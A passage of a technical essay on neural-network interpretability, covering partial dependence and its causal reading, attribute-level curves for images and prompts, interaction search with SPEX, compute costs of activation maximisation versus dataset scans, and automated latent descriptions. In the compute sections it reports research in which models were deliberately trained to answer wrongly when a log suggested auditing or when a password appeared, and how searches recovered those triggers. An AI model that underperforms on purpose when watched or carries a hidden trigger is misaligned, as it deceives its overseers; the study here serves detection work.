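A partial dependence curve can rise even when increasing the input would not increase the outcome in the real world. Padmanabhan and colleagues warn that explanations of a predictive model describe the associations it has learned, which need not be causal. Under some conditions, though, the curve can correctly be read as causal. Zhao and Hastie, in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*, observed that partial dependence has the same formula as the back-door adjustment, a standard method for estimating causal effects from observational data.

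Suppose doctors give a drug mostly to older patients. To estimate its effect, a researcher can compare treated and untreated patients of the same age, then average the differences over the age distribution of the whole population. Partial dependence does the same with a model's predictions, because it changes the treatment in every row of the data and keeps age unchanged.

Zhao (2024), in *Causal Perspectives on "Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables"*, distinguishes explaining a machine from explaining the world. If we only want to know how a model's output responds when we change one input, x₁, and hold the others fixed, partial dependence gives the average causal effect by construction. Conclusions about the world also require that the model predict the outcome well, and that the other inputs account for anything that influences both x₁ and the outcome without including consequences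 of x₁. The data must also contain a range of x₁ values for each kind of row, which is the same condition that prevents extrapolation.

The correlated example shows why the direction of causation matters. Suppose f describes how the real outcome arises, and x₂ influences x₁. Changing x₁ from 0 to 2 then does not change x₂, and the outcome rises by 2 on average, as the partial dependence curve shows. If x₁ instead influences x₂, raising it by 0.9 per unit, the same change also raises x₂ by 1.8, and the outcome rises by 7.22. Averaging over real rows gives this same result, although that method seemed to mix up the two effects.

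ALE gives 3.8 of this total, the part that comes directly from x₁ as x₂ rises with it. The other 3.42 comes through x₂. Zhao describes ALE as an accumulation of such direct effects, provided that nothing else influences both x₁ and x₂. *Causal Dependence Plots* (2023) shows that partial dependence also measures a direct effect, but with the other inputs held at their original values. The paper proposes plotting the total effect, in which the other inputs change in response, but this requires a causal model of how the inputs influence each other.

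The predictive model and its data cannot always supply that information. In an example from Zhao, x₁ and x₂ are independent random signs, each +1 or −1, and a model outputs x₂. If x₁ has no effect on x₂, flipping x₁ leaves the output unchanged. But x₂ could also be the product of x₁ and a third, hidden random sign, in which case flipping x₁ would flip x₂ and the output. The data and the model are the same in both cases, so the partial dependence, ICE and ALE curves for x₁ are flat in both.

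## What can partial dependence show when the inputs are pixels or words?

Partial dependence works best on networks with a few inputs that mean the same thing in every row of data. Many scientific networks are like this. *Dark Quest II* (Tanaka, Nishimichi and Kobayashi, 2026) describes one that predicts the matter power spectrum, which measures how strongly matter in the universe clumps together at each length scale. The network is an emulator, a fast approximation of a slow simulation. Its training data came from simulations of 1,000 possible universes, which differ in nine quantities, such as the density of matter and how strongly it clumps today.

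Tanaka and colleagues computed partial dependence on each of the nine quantities for a low-resolution version of the emulator, using 30 test universes as the dataset. They plotted the predicted spectrum's average percentage difference from each universe's original simulated spectrum, rather than the predicted spectrum itself. The curve for each universe therefore dips near the quantity's original value. The average curve shows how far the prediction moves, but not in which direction.

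Five of the nine quantities, including the curvature of space, had fairly weak effects. Low matter density and strong clumping changed the predictions most, which Tanaka and colleagues attribute to the small number of such universes in the training data. However, a perfect emulator's predictions would also change a lot there, because a universe with less matter has a different spectrum. The researchers warn that the curves do not measure the emulator's error at the new values. The curves are more useful for deciding what to check next. One rise, at extreme values of a quantity that describes dark energy, was partly due to a fault in a supporting network. Another, at low values of the Hubble constant, remains unexplained.

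### Training a network to follow a known curve

Scientists sometimes know roughly what a partial dependence curve should look like before they train a network. The strength of concrete, for example, rises roughly with the logarithm of its age. Claes and colleagues add this knowledge to the training loss:

loss = (1 − λ) × prediction error + λ × curve error.

The prediction error is the mean squared error. The curve error is the mean squared gap between the network's partial dependence and a target curve, which for concrete is a ln(age) + b. λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the curve error counts. If a and b are unknown, training alternates between adjusting the network to fit the curve and adjusting a and b to fit the network.

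The gap can be measured at values of the input that occur in the data or at evenly spaced values across a chosen range. This choice had a large effect on accuracy. In one experiment, Claes and colleagues trained networks only on concrete up to 15 days old and tested them on 706 older samples. Networks with evenly spaced constraints were nearly as accurate as when trained on all ages. Networks without a constraint did much worse, and constraining them only at ages in the training data helped little or did harm. In a similar experiment, networks predicted the pH of lakes and rivers from alkalinity and other features. They were trained on alkalinity values below 250 and tested on higher ones, and evenly spaced constraints again did best by a wide margin.

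The constraint also helped when data was scarce. On an artificial problem with two correlated inputs that mattered and eight that did not, constrained networks trained on 50 rows were about as accurate as unconstrained ones trained on 300, or more accurate. For concrete of all ages, the advantage was largest with 25 training rows and disappeared with 100. Training with the constraint takes longer, because each point on the curve requires predictions for many rows.

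A correct average does not guarantee correct individual predictions, however. Suppose a network computes

ln(age) × (1 + x₂),

where x₂ is another input that averages zero. Its partial dependence on age is exactly ln(age), so it satisfies the constraint, but it predicts that concrete weakens with age whenever x₂ is below −1. Claes and colleagues suggest constraining the ICE curves as well, which would help with such cases.

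### Why single pixels and words do not work

The pixel in row 100 and column 100 might show sky in one photograph and a dog's ear in the next. A partial dependence curve for that pixel would average over these unrelated cases. Changing one pixel also rarely affects a prediction much, so most of the curves would be nearly flat.

Neighbouring pixels are also strongly correlated, which leads to extrapolation. Suppose a unit detects edges by computing |p₁ − p₂|, the difference in brightness between two neighbouring pixels, on a scale from 0 to 1. If p₂ takes all values equally often, the partial dependence on p₁ is

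PD(p₁) = (p₁² + (1 − p₁)²)/2.

This curve falls from 0.5 at p₁ = 0 to 0.25 in the middle and rises back to 0.5, which suggests the unit responds most to very dark or very bright pixels. But in real photographs a dark pixel usually has dark neighbours, so the unit would barely activate. ALE would avoid the unrealistic pairs, but its curve would be roughly flat, because brightening p₁ raises the activation when p₁ is the brighter pixel and lowers it when p₁ is the darker one. Neither curve would show that the unit detects edges. *The What-If Tool* (2019), which describes Google's software for exploring models, says the software draws no partial dependence plots for images.

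Words have similar problems. If we replace the third word of every sentence with "never", "Her acting never fails to impress" stays the same, but "The film was dull" becomes "The film never dull". Most sentences in a large collection would become ungrammatical, so the average would mainly describe how the model handles ungrammatical text. Tokens also have no natural order, so the result would be a bar chart with one bar for each token in the vocabulary. *A Comprehensive Guide to Explainable AI* (2024) notes that partial dependence is less often used directly on language models, but can be adapted to models with structured inputs.

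### Choosing better coordinates

One way around these problems is to change a whole group of inputs together. Besides the nine quantities, the full Dark Quest emulator takes 150 values from a simpler, approximate spectrum. Changing one of these values alone would make no physical sense, so Tanaka and colleagues recalculated the approximate spectrum whenever they changed one of the nine quantities. This requires a reliable rule for how the group changes, and theirs came from the supporting network whose fault showed up in the dark energy curve.

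For images, the rule can be a known transformation such as rotation. Inouye, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Automated Dependence Plots*, rotated a picture of a stop sign and plotted the output of a network that recognised traffic signs with 97% accuracy. The network failed to recognise the sign when it was partly rotated, but succeeded again when it was almost upside down. The researchers concluded that the network was detecting a white horizontal region and ignoring the letters. Their plot is for one picture, so it resembles an ICE curve. Averaging such curves over many signs would give a form of partial dependence on the angle.

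If no suitable transformation is known, an autoencoder can learn new coordinates from the data. It compresses each input into a list of numbers, called latent variables, and reconstructs the input from them. *Using Deep Learning for Robust Classification of Fast Radio Bursts* (Arni, Blanco and Prabhu, 2025) applies this method to very short flashes of radio waves, most of which come from other galaxies. Some sources flash repeatedly, while others have been seen to flash only once. The network compressed 17 measurements of each burst into 16 latent variables, then used these to reconstruct the measurements and predict whether the source repeats.

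Arni and colleagues varied each latent variable from −3 to 3 and computed the partial dependence of the predicted probability of repetition. They also computed the partial dependence of the reconstructed measurements, to show what each latent variable meant physically. The most influential latent variable changed the average probability by 19 percentage points and was most closely related to two descriptions of the burst's spectrum. Eight of the 16 latent variables changed the average probability by more than 10 points.

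Training pushed the latent variables towards independent normal distributions, which should reduce extrapolation. But the method assumes that each latent variable stands for something people can name. Arni and colleagues labelled each one with the two measurements most correlated with it, and several shared the same measurements. The latent variables weren't strictly necessary here, because the 17 original measurements already had names. The method would be more valuable for raw signals or images, where the individual inputs don't have meaningful names.

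A generative model can provide coordinates with names from the start. Taylor-Melanson, Sadeghi and Matwin (2024), in *Causal Generative Explainers using Counterfactual Inference*, used an image generator G that draws handwritten digits with a chosen thickness, brightness and slant. A random list of numbers z controls the rest of the writing style. For a classifier f and attributes a, they calculated

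f̂(a) = E[f(G(z, a))],

the average output over different styles, which they estimated from four images. Fixing the thickness and averaging f̂ over the other attributes as well would give a partial dependence curve for thickness. Taylor-Melanson and colleagues did not draw one, and instead used f̂ to calculate importance scores for the attributes.

Other studies have edited faces in similar ways. *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms* (2020) uses grids of artificial faces, with a different attribute changing along each axis, to estimate the causal effect of an attribute on a classifier. *Image Counterfactual Sensitivity Analysis for Detecting Unintended Bias* (2019) describes changing an attribute gradually by moving in one direction through a generator's latent space. Neither method is strictly partial dependence, but both could supply the images for it.

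All such methods assume that the generator changes only the intended attribute. In the 2019 study's face dataset, smiling was strongly correlated with several other attributes, so a careless edit to one of them could also add a smile. The researchers balanced their data to prevent this. In *Explaining in Diffusion* (2024), 50 people rated whether edited pictures showed the intended change and nothing else. Such ratings can catch visible side effects, but a classifier may also respond to changes that people don't notice.

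For a language model, partial dependence can be computed for attributes of a prompt. A researcher could put the details of many loan applicants into a fixed template and draw an ordinary partial dependence curve of the probability that the model answers "yes" against income. This assumes that the template's wording has little effect on the result. An attribute such as politeness has no slot in a template, so another language model would have to rewrite each prompt to change its politeness and nothing else.

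Published examples of such curves seem to be rare. *Word Importance Explains How Prompts Affect Language Model Outputs* (2024) is related, but it scores how much words in a prompt affect the length, readability and topic of the answer rather than plotting curves for an attribute.

### Finding the interactions that matter in a text

Even with natural text, averages for single words can hide what matters, because the effect of a word depends so much on the others. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, give the example "Her acting never fails to impress". "Never" and "fails" usually sound negative, but together they make the sentence positive. Suppose a model gives these scores for positive sentiment when we mask one or both words:

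| | "fails" present | "fails" masked |
|---|---|---|
| "never" present | 2 | −2 |
| "never" masked | −2 | 2 |

The average score is zero with or without "never", and the same is true of "fails". If s₁ and s₂ are 1 when the corresponding word is present and −1 when it is masked, the score is 2s₁s₂, so it comes entirely from the interaction between the two words.

The score for any text can be written as a sum of products like this, each with a coefficient that gives the strength of the interaction. A 100-word text has 4,950 pairs of words and about 75 million groups of five, too many to test one by one. SPEX relies on the observation that only a few interactions usually have large coefficients. It works as follows:

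1. Mask many different sets of words in the text, and run the model on each version.
2. Choose the masks so that the results give the total coefficient for each of several hundred collections of interactions. If few interactions matter, many collections contain only one large coefficient.
3. Switch some words between present and masked in every version. A collection's coefficient changes sign if its main interaction contains an odd number of the switched words.
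4. Use the pattern of sign changes to work out which words are involved. An error-correcting code, of the kind used to send messages over noisy channels, allows for some misleading results.

In the example, switching "never" reverses the sign of the coefficient and switching "acting" does not, so the interaction includes "never" but not "acting".

Kang and colleagues tested how well the interactions found by their method, SPEX, could predict the model's output on new random masks. For long inputs, SPEX did up to 20% better than methods that score each word separately, and it could handle about 1,000 words. In a question-answering example with 128 sentences, the strongest three-way interaction it found was between the three sentences that people had marked as necessary for the answer. SPEX can fail if many interactions matter, and a long list of interactions can be slow to interpret.

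Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, found another pattern that makes the search easier. In samples from a sentiment task and an image-captioning task, when an interaction was among the strongest, usually more than 80% of the smaller interactions made by removing one word from it were too. ProxySPEX masks words at random, trains a set of small decision trees to predict the language model's output from the masks, and reads the interactions from the trees. Decision trees suit this pattern because they add one word at a time. ProxySPEX was as accurate as SPEX with about a tenth as many runs of the language model.

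The invented scores for "never fails" do not follow this pattern, because neither word has any effect on average. Splitting on either word first would not improve a tree's fit, so the tree could miss the interaction. Real models may rarely behave this way, but the evidence for the pattern comes from only two tasks.

Both methods give local explanations because they average over masked versions of one text, whereas partial dependence averages over a dataset. An interaction between "never" and "fails" in one review does not show how the model treats the phrase elsewhere. To find out, a researcher would have to repeat the search on many reviews that contain it and compare the coefficients.

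## Why do both methods scale poorly to very large networks?

Both methods run the network on many inputs and record the results, so the total computation is the computation for one run multiplied by the number of runs. The number of parameters, a common explanation for the poor scaling, mostly affects the computation per run, because neither method examines parameters one at a time. The number of runs depends on how many units or inputs a researcher wants to explain and how thoroughly, and someone then has to read the results.

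### The price of one pass

In a transformer, almost every parameter is a weight that multiplies one number per token and adds the product to a sum. That makes two operations, so a forward pass through a network with N parameters takes about 2N operations per token. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) adds a term for attention, the step in which tokens exchange information:

operations per token ≈ 2N + 2 × layers × context length × width.

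*Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) lists 36 layers and a width of 5,120 for Pythia-12B, the model used in the "for example" neuron study. The width is the number of values the network carries for each token. For a 12-token prompt, attention adds about 4 million operations per token to the 24 billion from the parameters, so we can ignore it.

A backward pass during training takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a guide for users of the JAX software library, explains that half of this work produces gradients for the parameters and the other half carries the gradient back to earlier layers. Activation maximisation needs only the second half because it doesn't change the parameters. For a network with N parameters, a forward and a backward pass together therefore take about 4N operations per token, compared with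 6N in training.

In a mixture-of-experts model, N is smaller than the full parameter count. Each layer contains many small networks called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. *EvoRouter* (2026) counts only the active parameters, because the other experts aren't run. One of its models, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, has 35 billion parameters but only 3 billion active ones, so a forward pass takes about 6 billion operations per token. That is a quarter of the figure for Pythia-12B, although Pythia-12B is only about a third of the size of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. However, neurons inside an expert that the router doesn't pick produce no activation and no gradient, so activation maximisation can get stuck as it did on the flat part of the toy unit.

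Parameters also take up memory, and a processor needs time to read them. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, gives the time for one pass over a batch of b tokens on a single graphics processor (GPU) as

max(pN/B, 2Nb/C),

where p is the number of bytes per parameter, B is the number of bytes the GPU reads per second, and C is the number of operations it performs per second. The first term is the reading time and the second is the arithmetic. They are equal when b = pC/(2B). With two bytes per parameter and figures close to those of Nvidia's H100 (10¹⁵ operations and 3.35 × 10¹² bytes per second), that is about 300 tokens. A pass over one token then takes about as long as a pass over 300, so both methods should process many inputs together. This is easy for partial dependence, because none of its runs depends on another. In activation maximisation, each step needs the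 result of the previous one, so only different candidates, restarts or targets can run side by side.

### Two cost formulas

For activation maximisation, the total cost is

targets × restarts × steps × cost of one step.

A target is a unit or any other value to be maximised. In a network with N parameters, one step of plain gradient ascent takes about 4N operations per token. In image transformers, each image patch counts as a token. Convolutional networks reuse each parameter at many positions, so a forward pass on one image takes far more than 2N operations.

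For partial dependence, the total cost is

curves × grid values × rows × cost of one forward pass.

Network size, N, affects each method's total compute only through the compute needed for one step or pass. Doubling N doubles the total, but so does doubling the number of targets or restarts in activation maximisation, or the number of grid values or rows in partial dependence. The time needed to read the results is the number of results multiplied by the minutes spent on each, so it doesn't depend directly on N.

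The number of rows needn't grow with the network either, because the sampling error depends only on how much the ICE curves differ and how many are averaged. If predictions at one grid value have a standard deviation of 0.2 across rows, 400 rows give a standard error of 0.2/√400 = 0.01, whatever the network's size. Heiß and colleagues show that only interactions contribute to this error once the curves are centred, so a larger network needs more rows only if it has learned stronger interactions.

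### Every neuron in Pythia-12B

Suppose a researcher wants to apply activation maximisation to every neuron in Pythia-12B. Biderman and colleagues don't list the number of neurons, but it follows from the parameter count. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* gives

N = 2 × width × layers × (2 × attention width + neurons per layer).

Pythia-12B has 11,327,027,200 parameters outside its embeddings. With an attention width of 5,120, the formula gives about 20,486 neurons per layer. The actual number is 20,480, which is four times the width. Biases and other small parameters account for the difference. The model's 36 layers have 737,280 neurons in total.

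One search took Thompson and colleagues about 200 seconds. The table shows what this implies for the whole model, assuming that a GPU costs $2 an hour and a reader costs $15 an hour. The GPU price is Erdil's assumption for an H100, a faster chip than the one used in these searches. The reader's rate is what Zimmermann and colleagues aimed to pay participants in their 2023 study of nine vision models.

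| Task | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| One search per neuron | 4.7 GPU-years | $82,000 |
| Sixty searches per neuron | 280 GPU-years | $4.9 million |
| One minute of reading per neuron | 12,300 hours | $184,000 |

Thompson and colleagues ran 60 searches on their "for example" neuron, which isn't excessive. If each search has a 5% chance of finding a particular trigger, it takes 59 searches to have a 95% chance of finding it at least once.

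With 10,000 GPUs, the 280 GPU-years would take about ten days, which a large company could manage but few academic groups could. Reading the images costs more than twice as much as running a single search per neuron, even at a minute per neuron, which is not long for working out what a neuron does. Testing whether people have understood the images costs still more. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated $25,000 for the roughly 7,000 units of GoogLeNet, and at the same price per unit, Pythia-12B would cost about $2.6 million.

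Comparing Pythia-12B with Pythia-70M, the smallest model in the same family, shows how much of this is due to parameters. Pythia-70M has 6 layers and a width of 512, which gives 12,288 neurons. Pythia-12B has 60 times as many neurons and about 600 times as many parameters outside the embeddings, so searching every neuron once takes about 36,000 times as many operations. The parameters account for the larger part of that increase, so the common explanation is partly right. But a single search on Pythia-12B still takes only 200 seconds. The total is large because the researcher has to run 737,280 searches, or 44 million with sixty searches per neuron.

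### Run times that do not follow the parameter count

Run times depend heavily on how a search works. Graham and colleagues used the same type of GPU as Thompson and colleagues, but on Gemma-2-2B, which has about a sixth as many parameters as Pythia-12B. Their prompts were three times as long, so with the same number of candidates each step should have taken about half the time. But each step took 1.05 seconds, compared with 0.67 for Thompson and colleagues. With 150 steps and three starts, one latent took almost eight minutes. At that rate, the 16,384 latents of one sparse autoencoder would take 90 GPU-days.

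With sparse autoencoders, the number of targets can also grow without the model getting larger, because the researcher chooses how many latents to train. *FADE* (2025), a study of automatic descriptions, uses two autoencoders for the same layer of the same model, one with about 16,000 latents and the other with about 65,000. Switching to the larger one quadruples the number of searches.

The image networks in the 2023 study had at most 89 million parameters, yet making images for them took much longer than a search on Pythia-12B. For most of the networks, Zimmermann and colleagues used 25 GPUs for about 12 hours to visualise 100 units, or three GPU-hours per unit. That is 54 times as long as a 200-second search on Pythia-12B, though on older GPUs. Each image search ran for at least 2,500 steps, and the researchers repeated it with different weights for the diversity term to find the largest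 weight at which the images still activated the unit as strongly as real photographs did. One batch of images took between 2 and 90 minutes, depending mostly on the width of the unit's layer, because the computation for the diversity term grows with the square of the number of channels.

In some newer methods, running the network under study takes almost none of the total time. *LINE* (2026) describes neurons in vision models by generating images and measuring how strongly they activate each neuron. On two convolutional networks, extracting the activations took 0.3% and 0.4% of the run time, and generating images took most of the rest. A network that took ten times as long to run would therefore make the whole procedure only about 4% slower. The method still took 534 seconds per neuron on DINOv3, a recent vision model, so 100 neurons needed almost 15 hours.

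### Searching or scanning

The alternative to searching is a dataset scan. Thompson and colleagues point out that the compute needed for searching grows in proportion to the number of targets, while a scan uses a fixed amount that thousands of targets can share. A scan can be shared because a single forward pass computes the activation of every neuron. Searching needs separate passes for each target, since a prompt being optimised for one neuron is usually useless for the others.

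For Pythia-12B, a scan of 500 million tokens takes

2 × 12 billion × 500 million = 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations.

On a GPU that performs 5 × 10¹³ operations per second, the scan takes 240,000 seconds, or 2.8 days. One search takes 200 seconds, so at one search per neuron, the scan is faster for more than about 1,200 neurons. At sixty searches per neuron, it is faster for more than 20. Averaged over all 737,280 neurons, the scan takes about a third of a second per neuron.

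The assumed speed is a cautious estimate. In 300 rounds, a search tests 76,800 candidate prompts of 12 tokens and runs a forward and a backward pass on another 2,400. This takes about 1.96 million operations per parameter, or 2.3 × 10¹⁶ for Pythia-12B. To finish in 200 seconds, the GPU must have performed about 1.2 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. At that speed, the scan would take 28 hours and become faster than searching at about 510 neurons.

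In this second comparison, a scan takes a billion operations per parameter and a search takes 1.96 million. Both totals grow in proportion to the parameter count, so a scan takes about 510 times as many operations as a search for a transformer of any size.

For image networks, scanning takes less compute than visualisation once there are two or more units to study. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that running a network on the whole ImageNet training set takes at most four GPU-hours, while visualising a single unit took about three.

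Storage need not be a problem, because a program can keep a running list of the best examples for each neuron and discard the rest. With 64 examples per neuron, the lists have about 47 million entries, whereas saving every neuron's activation on 500 million tokens would take over 700 terabytes at two bytes per activation. *FADE* keeps the top 1,000 sentences for each unit or latent, out of 89 million sentences containing 2.3 billion tokens.

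Even with scanning, some of the computation still grows with the number of targets. In *Circuit Insights* (2025), a scan of 24 million tokens took about 5 GPU-hours, and later analyses could reuse it. Analysing 1,000 latents then took another 8 GPU-hours, or 29 seconds each. At that rate, all 16,000 or so latents in one layer would take about 130 GPU-hours. A search may also be worth running for rare or unnatural inputs that the dataset lacks.

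### Partial dependence from ten inputs to every pixel

The number of forward passes needed to compute partial dependence for a model's output grows with the number of inputs, not the number of hidden units. The table shows how many passes it takes to draw a curve for every input, or a surface for every pair, with 20 grid values and 1,000 rows.

| Inputs | Every single input | Every pair |
|---|---|---|
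| 10 | 200,000 | 18 million |
| 50 | 1 million | 490 million |
| 150,528 (a 224 by 224 colour image) | 3 billion | 4.5 × 10¹⁵ |

With ten inputs, the computation is practical even for an enormous model. Suppose a researcher puts ten facts about loan applicants into a 200-token prompt and measures how each fact affects the answer. Running 200,000 such prompts through Pythia-12B would take 9.6 × 10¹⁷ operations, or a little over five hours at 5 × 10¹³ operations per second. A model with a trillion active parameters would need about 18 GPU-days. The work would have to be spread across dozens of GPUs because no single GPU could hold the model, but the total computation is small for anyone who can run such a model at all.

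A far smaller network can take more computation when its inputs are pixels. A vision transformer with 86 million parameters that cuts each image into 196 patches takes about 3.4 × 10¹⁰ operations per image. Computing the partial dependence curves for all 150,528 inputs would take 23 GPU-days, longer than the ten curves for the trillion-parameter model. The surfaces for all pairs of inputs would take about 97,000 GPU-years.

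Gradients can reduce the computation needed for single-input curves, because one backward pass gives the slopes for every input, as in DALE. A forward and a backward pass on each of 1,000 images take as much computation as 2,000 forward passes, so the vision transformer could provide the slopes for all 150,528 inputs in less than two seconds of arithmetic. This reduces the computation by a factor of 100 for ten inputs and 1.5 million for the image. The resulting curves show accumulated local effects rather than partial dependence.

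A backward pass starts from one chosen value and computes its gradient with respect to every input, so each new target needs another pass. A single forward pass computes the activations of all units. Gradients therefore save a lot of computation when estimating curves for many inputs, while scans save computation when finding examples for many units.

### Studying fewer targets

A researcher can also avoid much of the cost by explaining only part of the network. Even on a model with a trillion active parameters, a search like the one on Pythia-12B would take about 4.6 GPU-hours at the same speed. Sixty searches on each of ten latents would cost around $5,600 at $2 per GPU-hour.

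A random sample is enough for some questions. Before their study, Zimmermann and colleagues calculated that about 86 units per model would let them reliably detect a difference of ten percentage points in how well people predicted activations. That calculation doesn't depend on the number of units in the network, so the same sample size would work for a far larger model. But a random sample of a large network will probably miss any particular unit. If 100 of Pythia-12B's neurons played a part in some dangerous behaviour, a random sample of 86 would have about a 1% chance of including any of them.

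A better way to choose targets is to start from the behaviour. Graham and colleagues trained a model to answer science questions wrongly whenever a system log suggested that someone was auditing it. They first searched for prompts that raised the scores of wrong answers, but none resembled the logs that triggered the behaviour. They then trained a simple classifier to detect those logs from the model's activations and used the classifier's direction as the target. The new prompts were much closer to the real trigger and made the model answer wrongly in nearly 100% of cases. This direction was more useful than the general search, but the researchers needed examples of the trigger to find it.

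Reading can be cheaper too. In *FADE*, having a language model write descriptions cost $2.13 to $5.09 per 1,000 latents or neurons, depending on how many worked examples the prompt included. At that rate, describing every neuron in Pythia-12B would cost about $1,600 to $3,800, compared with $184,000 for a minute of human reading per neuron. The descriptions still need checking, but that has also become cheaper. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) reports that Delphi, an automatic scoring system, costs about 150 times less than the method OpenAI introduced in 2023. *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) introduces a score for vision units that correlates well with human test results. Where human judgement is still necessary, studies can also be made cheaper. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) describes one that compared five ways of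 describing neurons for $720, against the researchers' earlier estimate of $108,000.

### What cheaper computing would not fix

All these techniques reduce the number of runs or the effort of reading the results, but they don't make the results more meaningful. A polysemantic unit is still polysemantic no matter how quickly a search finds its maximum. More searches may find more of its triggers, but they don't show how often each one matters in normal use. Replacing neurons with latents only partly solves this, since *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* finds hidden polysemanticity in latents too. More capable networks don't seem to solve it either. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin and Goetschalckx, 2026) found no link between the performance of six vision transformers and how well people understood their features.

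For partial dependence, the pixel curves show most clearly that more compute isn't enough. A company could easily pay for 23 GPU-days, and the gradient version takes almost no compute, but single pixels would still be meaningless coordinates. The curves need better coordinates, such as thickness or angle, which faster hardware doesn't supply.

Interactions among many inputs are hard to compute and to interpret. With 20 grid values per input, each additional input in a partial dependence plot multiplies the number of combinations by 20. A full grid for ten inputs has 20¹⁰ (about 10¹³) combinations, before we average over any rows. Even if someone computed it, nobody could draw or read a surface in ten dimensions. Methods such as SPEX avoid the full grid, but only when few interactions matter.

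Activation maximisation has the same difficulty when a unit or behaviour depends on several tokens at once. Graham and colleagues also trained models to answer wrongly when a prompt contained a password. Evolutionary Prompt Optimisation found the one-word password "flower" in 5.1% of cases, but it never found "blooming flower" or "lovely blooming flower". Graham and colleagues attribute this to the search receiving no reward until the whole phrase is present. Until then, the gradient is uninformative and the search is close to guessing. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 2.5 billion sequences of two tokens and 125 trillion of three, so even a computer 1,000 times as fast could not extend a blind search by one token.

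### Which limit comes first

If the aim is to explain a whole network, the first limit on activation maximisation is the number of targets. With one search per unit, people's reading time costs more than the computing, but with sixty searches per unit, the computing costs far more than a minute of reading. The 2023 vision study is an example of the first case. It cost about $300 in electricity and about $12,000 for participants. Renting GPUs at $2 an hour for the roughly 2,400 GPU-hours would have cost about $4,800, still less than the participants.

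A well-funded team that wants to explain only a few chosen units can probably manage both the searches and the reading. The first limit is then that a maximum may not reveal enough about the unit, which is already a problem in small networks. The same is true if a scan replaces the searches and a language model does the reading.

The inputs are usually the first limit on partial dependence. If a model has ten named inputs, the method works much the same on a trillion-parameter network as on a small one, and strong interactions or correlations between inputs cause problems long before the amount of computation does. If the inputs are pixels or tokens, curves for single inputs stop being useful before they require too much computation. Computation becomes the first limit only when someone wants to examine all pairs or larger groups of inputs, and it then grows far faster with the number of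 inputs than with the number of parameters.

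## What do researchers use on very large models instead?

On very large language models, researchers seldom run a separate search for every unit. They usually scan a dataset for text that strongly activates a unit, then use another language model to interpret the results. Some researchers have also trained networks to generate activating text directly. Nothing has really replaced partial dependence on single tokens, but its central step, fixing one variable and averaging the outputs, is still useful for variables inside the network.

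### Describing latents automatically

The targets are usually the latents, or learned directions, of a sparse autoencoder. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, describe a pipeline with four steps:

1. Run the model on 10 million tokens of web text and record where each latent is active.
2. For each latent, choose 40 passages of 32 tokens that activate it, and mark the activating tokens.
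3. Ask a language model, Llama 3.1 70B, to describe what the passages have in common.
4. Give only the description to a language model and test whether it can recognise new passages that activate the latent.

For example, one latent was active on "return", "go back" and "retreat", and its description mentioned words for movement that often indicate a return. The researchers applied the pipeline to millions of latents in two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. They estimated that describing a million latents would cost $200.

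Earlier work scored descriptions by simulation, in which a language model predicts the activation on every token. Paulo and colleagues argue that a description should mainly separate text that activates a latent from text that does not, which also takes less compute to test. They compared several scores with human ratings of 81 descriptions.

| Score | What it tests | Cost per 100,000 latents | Correlation with human ratings |
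|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | Can a model tell whether the right tokens are marked? | $676 | 0.69 |
| Simulation | Can a model predict the activation on each token? | $3,600 | 0.60 |
| Detection | Can a model tell which passages activate the latent? | $588 | 0.59 |
| Surprisal | Does the description make activating text easier to predict? | – | 0.34 |
| Embedding | Is the description numerically similar to activating text? | $50 | 0.32 |

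Fuzzing and detection catch different mistakes. A description that names the right word but the wrong context can score well on fuzzing and badly on detection. At these prices, testing a million descriptions by detection costs about 29 times as much as writing them.

Latents scored much higher than neurons. Descriptions by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the stronger model, scored about the same as those by Llama, and both were similar to descriptions written by a person.

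### Why the strongest examples are not enough

Paulo and colleagues also compared descriptions based only on a latent's strongest examples with descriptions based on examples from its whole activation range. They tested both on more than 500 latents, using passages from every tenth of the range. Descriptions based on the strongest examples were better at rejecting text that did not activate the latent, but they missed more of the text that activated it weakly. Descriptions based on the whole range had better coverage, though some were too vague. A test that used only the strongest passages would not have shown this difference.

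A scan can also miss a latent altogether. In an autoencoder with about 131,000 latents per layer, 15% of the latents never activated on the 10 million tokens, compared with only 1% on text closer to the autoencoder's training data.

Finally, the text that activates a latent may not show what the latent does. One latent in Gemma 2 9B makes the model produce words about reputation, but the text that activates it has no simple pattern. The description based on that text scored 0.6 on detection, where guessing would score 0.5.

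### Adding a latent's effect on the output

Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, therefore describe latents by the words they promote. Their first method, VocabProj, multiplies a latent's direction by the model's output weights, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score. The second, TokenChange, sets the latent to a high value m in 32 random prompts and computes

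change for a token = average of (its score with the latent at m − its normal score).

This is one point on a partial dependence curve, with a latent in place of an input, except that the normal score is subtracted. Like partial dependence, it can hide effects that cancel out across prompts, and forcing a value can create combinations of activations that otherwise never occur.

The two kinds of evidence can complement each other. One latent responded to text about business and competition and promoted words about war. Together, these observations suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

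Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested descriptions of about 12,000 latents and neurons in four models. For the input test, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the latent and five that should not, and the description passed if the first five had a higher average activation. For the output test, a language model had to match the description to text generated with that latent amplified, rather than to text generated with either of two others amplified. Descriptions based on activating examples usually did better on the input test and those based on outputs on the output test, with gaps of up to 15–30%. Combining the two kinds generally did best on both tests.

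The output-based descriptions also helped to find text that activates latents that had seemed "dead" because nothing in a dataset activated them. Gur-Arieh and colleagues generated prompts from the descriptions and the tokens each latent promotes. These prompts activated 62% of the dead latents tested in one type of autoencoder and 9% in another. In most successful cases, a single token after the start-of-text marker was enough.

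### Reading weights and circuits

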